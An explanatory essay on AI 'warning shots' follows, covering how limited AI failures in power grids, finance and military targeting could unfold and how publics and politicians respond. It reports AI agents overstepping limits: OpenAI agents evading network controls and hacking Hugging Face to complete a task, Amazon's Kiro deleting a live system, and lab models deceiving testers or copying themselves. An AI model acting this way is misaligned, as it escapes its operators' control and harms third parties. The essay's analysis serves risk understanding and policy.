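# AI warning shots: how a limited AI failure could unfold, and how the public and politicians would respond

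## What a warning shot is

Suppose an AI system that helps balance electricity supply starts shutting down power stations in four neighbouring countries, and its operators cannot stop it. Homes and hospitals go without mains power for a week before engineers isolate the system and restore the supply.

Writers on AI risk would call this a candidate for a warning shot. The phrase comes from soldiers, who fire past an approaching vehicle to make its driver stop. Applied to AI, it means an event that does limited harm but that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. Often the larger danger they have in mind is that companies will build systems more capable than any human and fail to control them, with human extinction as the worst outcome. A 2026 essay, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, treats extinction as the expected result of building such systems and supports a call by the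 research institute MIRI for an immediate halt to frontier development. Many others think that outcome is very unlikely and worry more about an accidental war or an engineered pandemic.

The definition has two parts, an event and the conclusion people draw from it. The event here is a blackout. It is a bounded failure, meaning an AI failure whose damage stops well short of threatening humanity, however people interpret it afterwards. People can agree on every detail of the blackout and still draw different conclusions. An electrical engineer might decide that utilities should never have connected the software to so many power stations. A defence minister might suspect a foreign government. A salesman for a rival product will see a reason to buy better AI. A researcher who already fears losing control of AI will see the blackout as a small version of that, and is the only one of the four to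 take it as a warning shot.

### A conclusion, not an observation

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was writing about Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, people set the transcripts to music, and Microsoft patched the product. Gwern expects most early warnings to look like that, because a system too weak to do damage will also look clumsy when it tries, and each harmless episode makes the next one easier to dismiss. The near misses of the Cold War are similarly ambiguous. Some people cite them as proof of how close nuclear war came, and others as proof that it was never going to happen, since nobody has destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon since 1945.

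Gwern also calls the term viciously circular, because people say they will believe in a risk once they see a warning shot, but by a warning shot they mean whatever would make them believe in the risk. An early definition, in Kokotajlo's *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), does have this form. It defines a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. Kokotajlo set the threshold at more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. By that test, nobody can classify an event until opinion has moved. One commenter pointed out that a very good book would qualify. Another doubted that even COVID-19 would meet this threshold as a warning about pandemics that could end humanity, and thought that in the hardest cases everything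 would depend on how far people were willing to generalise.

Giving the event and the conclusion separate names breaks the circle. One can describe a bounded failure without asking anyone's opinion, and then ask who changed their mind and whether they had good reason to. Ordinary reasoning about evidence helps with the matter of good reason. If D is the larger danger and E the blackout, then

odds of D after E = odds of D before E × P(E if D is real) / P(E if D is not real).

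Someone who always expected badly tested software to cause outages, whether or not AI is dangerous, would consider an outage about equally likely either way, so seeing one gives them no reason to change their mind. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* includes unexpectedness among its conditions for a successful warning shot for a similar reason, since an observation that the observer fully predicted changes no beliefs. Engineers also did contain the system, which a sceptic may fairly count as evidence against the danger.

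Gwern infers that there will be no warning shots because observers can explain any event away, but it does not follow that they all will. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed its part. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI* that by late August OpenAI was using the phrase "warning shot" itself. The hacker and security expert Marcus Hutchins was struck more by OpenAI's announcement than by the break-in, and told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the announcement was public relations first and an admission second.

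### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

In a loss of control, an AI system acts in ways its developer or operator did not intend and cannot promptly stop. The imagined blackout is an example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July break-in in similar terms, reporting that the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

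In misuse, a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, and the system may do exactly what that person wants. Misuse can still count as an AI failure because the safeguards that should have made the system refuse did not work. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives two examples. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, partly disrupted a hacking operation in which an AI agent had done most of the work on its own. In 2025 and 2026 intruders used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take large amounts of private data.

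In a malfunction, the system does the job its operator gave it, but does it badly. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) relayed one example. In the spring of 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war". The story may be untrue, as Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described it in early October as lacking independent verification.

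The cause of a failure matters because it suggests a remedy. After a case of misuse, a legislator will think about who may have access to a model and how closely its developer should watch for abuse. After a malfunction, the more obvious remedies are better testing and a human check before anyone acts on the output. Loss of control bears more directly on the fear that future systems will escape human direction, so people who hold that fear have this kind of accident most in mind. But a malfunction can also point to a large danger. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two critics of the AI industry, discussed the vessel story in a Guardian op-ed that Slashdot summarised. They argued that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. A war that began with a chatbot's error would be an enormous harm, so Gebru and Bender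 were in effect treating the episode as a warning about unreliable AI.

Real cases will not always be easy to classify. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had not gone rogue, since OpenAI had given it a task and it had cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. The two men largely agree about what the agent did, but disagree about how far an instruction to reach a goal covers the means. A court or a minister would have to judge the same question.

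### Near misses, demonstrations and surprises

Some authors use "warning shot" for events that harm nobody. The vessel story is a near miss, since by every account the two sides avoided a clash. Gwern holds that only near misses are properly called warning shots, and gives the example of soldiers who fire a warning at a vehicle and, when it keeps coming, kill the people inside, which everyone calls a shooting. Writers on AI policy have mostly moved away from this strict usage. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, for example, applies the term to events that often do cause harm, though less than the extinction they are supposed to warn of.

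Laboratory demonstrations could also count as warning shots. Researchers place a model in an artificial setting and record it, for example, deceiving its testers or trying to copy itself to another computer. Such a demonstration can be better evidence than an accident because other researchers can repeat it. But the experimenters chose the setting, which weakens the evidence. Gwern expects that if researchers need elaborate prompting to bring out a hostile persona, people will say the prompt produced it.

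Some writers also count surprising new capabilities as warning shots, even when nothing has gone wrong. One example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made many people take AI more seriously. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a hypothetical example in which a drone running AI-written software beats ten older drones in a dogfight. That would certainly get generals' attention, but the essay concedes that they might respond by investing more.

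From here on, "warning shot" means a bounded failure that has done real harm outside the laboratory and that people take as evidence of a much larger danger from AI. The Hugging Face break-in narrowly meets the harm requirement. According to Stokel-Walker, the company said early on that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

This narrow sense leaves out changes of mind that no accident sets off. Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* uses the broader term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high among the relevant audience that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident or a book might cause such a moment. The relevant audience depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies might require convincing only their leaders, whereas a national law requires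 convincing people in government and perhaps the public.

### Why accidents matter to politics

Advocates of strict AI regulation want governments to restrict a fast-growing industry to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened and that, in many versions of the argument, would be caused by systems that do not exist yet. Companies would bear the costs now and can say what they are, but if the policy works, nothing happens, and no minister can show that to voters. After a week-long blackout caused by AI, legislators would not have to endorse a forecast to justify acting, because their constituents would have lost power and would want to know why. Some people in the industry have said that their own support for tougher measures depends on this kind of evidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that much more significant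 action might well become necessary, but that it would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that address it.

The essay *Warning shots* illustrates the psychology with a blood test. Its author, then in their early twenties and living in Rome, ate pizza several times a week despite knowing it was unhealthy, and changed habits almost at once when a routine test showed high triglycerides. The test made a known risk more salient, so it weighed more in the author's choices. The analogy to AI is limited. The result concerned the author's own body, it came from a laboratory with no obvious stake in the matter, and the remedy was to eat less pizza. After an AI accident, the harm may have fallen on strangers, the company with the best records may have reasons to keep them private, and people may not agree about what to do.

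### From failure to rules

Several steps separate an accident from a new law, and different people control each of them:

1. Failure. An AI system does harm, and the harm ends. (Some researchers doubt that any such failure will come before the catastrophe itself.)
2. Disclosure. The company responsible announces what happened, or a victim, an official or a reporter gets there first.
3. Blame. The parties dispute whether AI caused the harm and, if it did, which people should answer for it.
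4. Coverage. Journalists settle on a framing: they select some aspects of the event and so suggest a cause, a culprit and a remedy.
5. Opinion. The audience changes what it believes about AI, or how much AI weighs in its votes, or neither.
6. Political contest. Politicians, companies and campaigners fight over what the event calls for.
7. Rules. A legislature or an agency imposes new obligations, or everyone settles for voluntary promises.

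An event can stall at any of these. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers several cases. A pandemic engineered with AI's help would be horrifying but might still stall at the stage of blame. Scientists have not resolved the origin of COVID-19 or where the 1918 influenza began, and proving that a language model had helped would be harder still. Attacks on power grids have made less impression than one might expect. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security profession remembers it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, yet it led to panic buying, queues for petrol and direct White House involvement. An event can also reach the political contest and become an argument for more AI, since a government may respond to AI-assisted attacks by buying AI defences.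 Guest points out that officials who fully accept the danger may still do nothing, because they think the benefits are worth the risk or because no country trusts its rivals to hold back as well.

The stages don't always happen in the order listed. Fortune gave its verdict on the Hugging Face break-in five weeks before OpenAI published its longer account, and a president can sign an order before anyone has polled the public. The failure may not be the stage that matters most. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, observed that little about the Hugging Face hack was new, and suggested asking why this one had drawn a strong response.

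Suppose, for illustration, that a failure has a 70% chance of getting through each of the six steps from one stage to the next, independently of the others. Then roughly one failure in eight would lead to new rules (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). Independence is the weakest assumption here, because a disaster bad enough to force disclosure would probably also fill the news and frighten voters. Most real failures are therefore likely to stop at an early stage, while a few get through every stage and lead to new rules.

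## How an AI failure in civilian infrastructure could unfold

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as code, networks or machinery. It can cause an outage by itself only if someone has given it operating authority, which is permission to change live equipment without a person approving each change. For example, an agent has operating authority if it can shut down a power station by itself based on a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand. A model that only produces the forecast does not, although a bad forecast can mislead the engineer who reads it.

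### Where agents have operating authority

Most of the AI uses that utilities have disclosed in 2026 give the AI no operating authority. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities that use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that hold back from more because the outputs are uneven or impossible to audit. At Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, AI agents prepare data for studies of whether the grid can take a new power station, but engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools to help control-room staff through storms and attacks, but the tests described in AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center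 Loads* are in the laboratory's own operations centre. A "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks, mentioned in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, has so far only received research funding, as one of 278 projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July.

AI already has some narrow kinds of authority over infrastructure. Grid operators use it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, and in some commercial buildings it adjusts the heating and cooling automatically. When RAND's researchers modelled this kind of heating control during one bitterly cold week in Europe, it more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Such gains give utilities a reason to grant AI more authority.

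Cloud companies have given agents more authority. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated part of a live system, and that a cost-tracking service went down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the permissions an engineer had set. In finance, conventional software has placed trades and blocked payments without human approval for decades, and an agent that replaced it could inherit that authority. There seems to be no public register of the authority that companies have granted to agents, so its extent is uncertain.

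### From a wrong instruction to an outage

Suppose a grid operator tells an agent to keep costs down while holding 10% of generating capacity in reserve, but doesn't specify that the reserve must be able to reach the places that need it. The agent could meet that target with power stations whose spare power cannot reach a city because the line between them is overloaded. In Bracy's *AI risks are here* (2026), Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute warned that with AI "sometimes what it optimizes away is the very thing you needed". Wrong data can lead to the same schedule even when the goal is sound.

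Staff could catch the mistake if they checked every instruction, but they may not have time. If an agent issues 200 instructions an hour and each takes three minutes to check carefully, checking them all would occupy ten engineers full time. A company that bought the agent to save labour is unlikely to hire that many people to check its work.

The failure can then spread. When a transmission line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines, which may also overload. Problems can also spread between organisations. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that its overall performance began to decline as more of its operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to them. Eventually staff suspend the agent, which may take seconds, and restore service by hand.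 Restoring service can take hours because staff must work out what state the equipment is in and restart it in a safe order.

A similar outage, which involved no AI, led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop departures across the United States on 13 November 2026. A contractor's technician in Arkansas was struggling to install a router and did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. He forced the installation, which sent a flood of signals across the network through a backup copper line. The problem reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct en-route traffic, and flights did not resume until 8:15 that evening, as Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. An AI agent given the same task, and equally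 unaware of the fault, might also have forced the installation, perhaps at several sites at once.

### What keeps the damage bounded

Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working during the FAA's outage, and about 3,500 aircraft landed safely, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. Most infrastructure has similar backups or safeguards. Protective relays disconnect a power line before it burns out, and a water tower keeps supplying a town after the pumps stop. Staff can open valves and close circuit breakers by hand. An agent on the main network cannot switch off a safety system that runs on a separate network.

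Companies remove these limits for ordinary reasons. They may let an agent change relay settings because fixed settings waste capacity, or connect two networks so that an engineer can work from home. They close staffed sites, and the people who knew how to run the plant by hand retire. Many utilities may also buy the same agent, so one bad update could reach all of them on the same day.

Payment systems have fewer physical limits. At the panel Bracy covered, Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at Oxford, said people could come to feel they were no longer in control of their money. She pointed to Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed within 48 hours without AI being involved. A bank might lose its depositors even if it repaired its software by the evening.

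### Three accidents without AI

On 14 August 2003, a software fault silently stopped the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, while operators still thought the system was working normally. Shortly after 4 p.m. the remaining lines overloaded, and within minutes some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

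The joint US-Canadian investigation concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, before the last critical line failed, could have prevented the blackout. People hesitate to black out their own customers. An agent could order that cut in seconds, but it would have needed to know that the lines were down. FirstEnergy's staff received worried phone calls from outside that contradicted their screens, a warning that an agent reading only the utility's own data would have missed.

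Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a disused routine, and orders meant for the new code activated it. The routine kept buying and selling because an earlier change had disconnected the function that signalled when an order was complete. Before the market opened, staff had received 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

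An agent might well have read all 97 emails, but it might also have been harder to stop. Knight's routine repeated a single mistake, whereas an agent told to complete its orders could split them up or try another route when a trading limit blocked it. This is plausible, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got around network controls in pursuit of their task.

The CrowdStrike outage began on 19 July 2024, when the security company sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world. The file required 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, so the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had gone down, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost service. Nearly all the machines were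 working again within about ten days. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

An agent monitoring crash reports would probably have helped at first, because it could have withdrawn the file within minutes. It could have done much less for the machines that had already crashed, because a computer that cannot start cannot run an agent. If companies come to rely on agents for repairs, a fault like this one would disable the repair system along with the machines it was meant to repair.

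### A hypothetical blackout, hour by hour

The scenario below is invented. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that this kind of scenario analysis describes plausible events rather than certain ones.

A hypothetical grid operator supplies five million people in a hot, dry region. Its AI scheduling agent chooses which power stations run and sends them start and stop instructions. Engineers used to approve each schedule, but after they had accepted nearly every one for six months, the operator dropped that step.

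At 05:00 the agent draws up the day's schedule. Overhead lines heat up and sag in hot, still weather, so they can carry less power. The agent calculates each line's limit from a weather feed, which froze overnight and is repeating figures from the day before. The day before was mild, but today will reach 38 °C. The demand forecast comes from another supplier and is correct. The agent therefore plans to bring in a lot of cheap hydropower over four lines from the north, and tells two gas-fired stations near the main city to shut down. The shift engineer sees a summary showing the reserve target met and costs below plan. The stations' crews see an ordinary stop instruction. Three records already hold evidence of what happened: the agent's log, which contains the stale temperatures; the weather company's server, which has the right ones; and the stations' logs, which give the time of the instruction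 and the account that sent it.

By 13:00 the lines are hot and heavily loaded. Separate software in the control room tests whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line. It finds no problem because it uses the same weather feed. A maintenance crew calls on a recorded phone line to report a power line hanging low. The dispatcher's screen shows the line at 82% of its limit, so the dispatcher thanks the crew and takes no action.

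A power line touches a tree at 15:10 and its relay disconnects it. Alarms sound in the control room, and some customers notice their lights flicker. Within forty seconds the agent has changed the output of eleven power stations, but its line limits are still wrong, so it keeps importing as much power as before. Staff at the neighbouring grid operator see the flows swing and call to ask why, but nobody can tell them.

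A second line fails at 15:24. The shift supervisor suspends the agent, and it stops at once, so this is a malfunction rather than a loss of control. But the gas-fired power stations need about four hours to restart. She can now only cut off part of the city deliberately, and she spends several minutes asking how much. The control-room recordings capture that conversation, and the agent's log shows when she suspended it.

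At 15:31 the third line fails and the fourth follows within seconds. The region is now on its own, with demand of 12.5 gigawatts and only 10 gigawatts of generation. Generators slow down when demand exceeds supply, and the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America, begins to fall at roughly

rate of fall = 60 × shortfall / (2 × H × running capacity),

where H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output. If H is 4 seconds, the rate is 60 × 2.5 / (2 × 4 × 10), or about 1.9 hertz per second. Automatic switches start disconnecting neighbourhoods at 59.5 hertz, about a quarter of a second later. That might have been enough with the gas stations running, because stations close to a city also hold up its voltage. Without them the voltage collapses, and the other stations disconnect to protect themselves. By 15:32 all five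 million people have lost power.

Traffic lights are dead and lifts have stopped, and many people assume an attack. The operator's spokesman says, correctly, that several transmission lines failed in the heat. In the control room, engineers begin a "black start". Most large power stations need electricity to start up, so the engineers start a small hydroelectric station on batteries, use it to power a bigger one, and reconnect the region district by district to keep supply and demand in balance. Hospitals run on diesel generators. By 20:00, the batteries at some phone masts have run out and water pressure is falling in tall buildings. A fifth of customers have power by 22:00. The last get it back at about 18:00 the next day, some 27 hours after the collapse.

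Investigators could easily work out the order in which the lines failed. According to AZoM, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led an effort after the 2003 blackout to install precise measuring devices across the American grid, and these would provide the electrical record. To establish the AI's role, investigators would also need the agent's own log of what it read and did, the version of the model and the permissions the operator had given it. The agent would need to have had its own account, because if it had used an engineer's login, its order would look like a human's in the gas stations' logs. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. Even with complete records, a sceptic could say that a human scheduler would have made the same plan from the same frozen feed. The sceptic may be right, although a person who had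 been outside that morning might have doubted the temperatures on the screen.

Even when records exist, investigators may also have trouble getting them. After the November ground stop, the US transportation secretary complained that the contractor had failed to provide its network logs. The contractor told Reuters that officials had had access to them since the day after the outage, Travel Noire reported. Officials had cleared the FAA's new AI system by ten o'clock on the night of the outage (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*), but the preliminary account of what had gone wrong took nearly three weeks.

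### Attacks

Accidents usually leave backup systems intact, but a competent attacker tries to disable them first. On 23 December 2015 hackers took control of operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about thirty substations. They also flooded a call centre with calls, wiped computers and corrupted the devices that relayed commands to the substations. Crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within six hours.

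A year later, close to midnight, attackers took a transmission substation near Kyiv out of service for about an hour. This time they used malware that could send commands to the breakers on its own. The security firm Dragos later argued that they had also tried to disable protective relays, so that engineers who restored the power would damage their own equipment. That part of the attack failed, but if it had worked, repairs could have taken far longer than an hour.

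In May 2021, criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's business network through an old remote-access account and locked its files. They didn't touch the pumps or valves, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution and kept it closed for five days. The pipeline carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and once drivers started panic buying, thousands of petrol stations ran dry. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million.

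The attackers in Ukraine blacked out part of the country remotely, which worries engineers far more than locked files in a billing system. But the petrol queues in America made a much larger impression on the public. If a nervous company shut down an essential service in response to a technically minor AI failure, that failure could therefore make a larger impression than a serious one that staff repaired overnight.

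AI would most likely contribute to an attack by supplying labour. The 2015 hackers spent more than six months inside the distributors' networks learning how to operate them. Strait told the panel in Bracy that cyber defence had long relied on attacks being costly, slow and dependent on expertise, and that newer models were changing this. An attacker with capable agents might study dozens of utilities in the time it once took to study three.

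### The Minnesota water attacks

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers reached control equipment at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Officials counted a system as affected if they found malicious activity in it, whether or not the water stopped, FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* explains. The worst reported case was in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, where the attackers shut down the well and treatment plant controls. The city asked residents to use less water for a few hours, according to WTOP's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). Workers restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, and nobody lost service. The mayor told CBS News in *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* that Braham's tower typically holds two days' supply.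 Most of the other utilities kept the water flowing under manual control, WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports.

The attacks extended well beyond Minnesota. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 water systems attacked in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. Typically the utilities had connected their controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, directly to a cellular modem, with no separate network to protect them. Denis Calderone, a security executive whom SC Media quoted, said CISA had confirmed that attackers were disabling safety shutdowns while leaving operators' displays looking normal. That would be more serious than the stoppage in Braham, because it removes both a physical limit and the staff's chance of noticing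 a problem.

No government has publicly named a culprit. Researchers at the security firm Tenable suspect an Iran-linked group called CyberAv3ngers, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). CBS News reported that investigators also considered whether someone else had imitated Iranian hackers. In December, Gulf News' *From FBI chief to US jails* still described Iranian involvement as suspected.

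No one has publicly established that AI played a part in the water attacks. On 19 August the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* called a link to the water attacks likely, but that was the magazine's inference. The agencies were describing reconnaissance and preparation for later attacks, and the FBI had said that the water attacks targeted a different make of controller, Allen-Bradley. The same hackers could have targeted both makes, since earlier federal warnings about Iranian groups covered several brands.

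The utilities may never learn from their own records whether a person or a language model wrote the script that sent the commands. If a controller keeps a log, it can show which commands arrived and when, but not who or what wrote the script.

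## How an AI failure in military equipment could unfold

Armed forces use AI in three main ways, and each tends to fail differently. Targeting software recommends targets to people, who may accept a wrong identification because they have no time to check it. Some weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and may hit civilians or friendly troops. Warning systems, which are meant to detect signs of an enemy attack, can raise false alarms. Military accidents also have fewer physical safeguards than power cuts, because nothing like a backup generator or water tower protects people once a missile has been fired at them.

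### Software that recommends targets

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones and radar. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool then proposes a weapon for each target. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

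Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said at a conference (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Between those months, the United States went to war with Iran and struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026), and NATO bought its own version in 2025.

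An American intelligence chief has said that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One US Army corps reportedly used it so that about 20 people could match the output of a 2,000-person targeting staff. If 20 people had to check recommendations at that maximum rate, each would have 72 seconds per target. Staffs presumably don't run the system at full speed for long, but even ten minutes per target may not be enough to find out what has happened to a building since a satellite last photographed it.

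On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US air strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes how the site had once belonged to a military compound, but by 2026 had its own walls, separate entrances and a playground. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so the warning never reached the commanders.

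People familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that staff had apparently expected Maven to catch stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that finding such flaws was not its responsibility and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. No published reporting shows that AI chose the school by itself, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. These accounts are compatible, because people made the decisions and one of their mistakes may have been assuming that the software had done a check nobody had assigned to it.

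### Robots and automatic weapons

Ukraine has gone furthest in using ground robots to attack. In December 2024, its forces used robots instead of infantry in an assault near Lyptsi, according to the Institute for the Study of War, cited in Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*. In the summer of 2025, a brigade sent four robots, each carrying 30 kg of explosives, against a position that infantry had twice failed to take. One blew up the bunker's entrance, another stopped outside, and the Russians inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering (the brigade's account, in The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*). Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 9,000 missions by armed ground robots in March 2026, up from 2,900 the previous November.

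These robots are a poor example of autonomy, however, because people steer them. In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers to attack Russian lines near Lyman, and operators drove all the robots by remote control, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). Russian drones beat them back, Axe wrote in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). Soldiers still have to hold captured ground, or at least come forward to replace the robots' batteries.

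Weapons that fire without a person choosing each target have existed for decades and are mostly defensive. Warships and air-defence batteries have automatic modes because an incoming missile can leave too little time for a person to decide whether to fire. Radio jamming now gives armies a reason to let attack drones choose targets themselves. A remotely controlled drone usually fails its mission when it loses its radio link, but one that can recognise a target by itself may carry on.

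### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. It is hard to train out of people because trusting a reliable machine is usually sensible. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and may not have time to check it. Three cases from the Cold War and the Iraq War show that whether an operator catches a machine's error depends heavily on the time available and on what else the operator can see.

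On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. But an operator had left his identification equipment set to the area around the airport where the flight had taken off, and he apparently picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. He reported a likely F-14 fighter. Other crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Aegis's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings. The system had also given the flight a new tracking number, which may have added to the confusion.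 The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

Automation bias explains only part of this. The crew accepted a wrong identification from one piece of equipment, but they also overlooked correct altitude readings from another. The navy's investigators put much of the blame on stress and on sailors' expectation of an attack, which led them to misread the data as evidence of one.

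The Patriot cases are closer to pure automation bias. Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify aircraft and missiles and, in automatic mode, fire at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile heading for the battery's radar. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot computers displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. By one published account, an officer ordered the launchers to stand ready but did not intend them to fire, and the system was in automatic mode. It fired and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

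A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later noted that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. That training would have made more sense under a heavy missile bombardment. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. A system that misidentified only one sortie in 10,000 would still have produced about four false targets.

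The most dangerous of the three false alarms, which killed nobody, came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched Soviet missiles himself, and other officers might have stopped a retaliation if he had reported the attack as real. But he decided what to tell them, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

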